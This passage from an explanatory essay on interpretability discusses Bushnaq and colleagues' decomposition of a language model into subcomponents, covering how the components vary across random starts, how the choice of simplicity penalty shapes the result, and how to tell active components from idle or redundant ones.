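If different runs of a decomposition found the same components, that would be good evidence of the hidden discrete encoding that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not rule out. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition of the language model from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained subcomponents score about 0.13. The average for whole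 subcomponents was 0.28. Arbitrary splits like the one in the identity matrix could explain some of the disagreement, but grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the average only to 0.32.

The number of components was more stable than which components were found. About 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens, whether the researchers supplied half as many subcomponents as in the main run or four times as many. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, split features further as they grow. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

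The result also depends on what counts as simple. Suppose a matrix stores that dogs have fur and that cats have fur. The two terms combine into one:

fur × dogᵀ + fur × catᵀ = fur × (dog + cat)ᵀ.

This is still a rank-one matrix. The minimality error is the same whether the two facts share one component or have two, but the penalty on frequently used subcomponents favours two. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced that penalty for a similar reason. Without it, 64 separate circuits in a known toy construction could merge into eight components. They describe their measures of simplicity as stand-ins for a principled one that nobody has found yet.

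The analyst chooses the measure, but the network determines how well any decomposition can score on it. If every input needed all the components, no penalty could make the network run accurately on only a few. Decomposing an untrained network with the same settings would help show how much of the result comes from training.

### Active and idle components

Even if a decomposition isn't unique, it can make clear what it means to say that the network used one stored item while another was idle. A component is idle on an input if weakening it by any amount, alone or together with other idle components, leaves the output almost unchanged. For example, in the two-weight network that stores 3 for dogs and 1 for cats, the cat term is idle when the network receives the dog code. The rule about combinations matters because two components can cancel each other out. Removing both might change nothing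 even though removing either one would change the output, so neither is idle.

Redundant components are harder to classify. Suppose Inspector Clouseau's network has one component for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train, and either is enough for the answer "lying". The network still gives that answer if either component is removed, but not if both are. Either one can therefore count as idle, but not both, and the minimality error is the same whichever is chosen. Causal importance therefore doesn't determine which component produced the answer, though it would be natural to say that both did.

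If Clouseau's belief about the hotel were idle instead, its component would read nothing from the current activations. A researcher can check this separately from the component's causal importance, and could use both measurements to distinguish a belief that contributed redundantly from one that stayed idle, if each belief had its own component. But in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the components they examined mostly carry more general information, such as that a word refers to a woman or that a bracket is still open.
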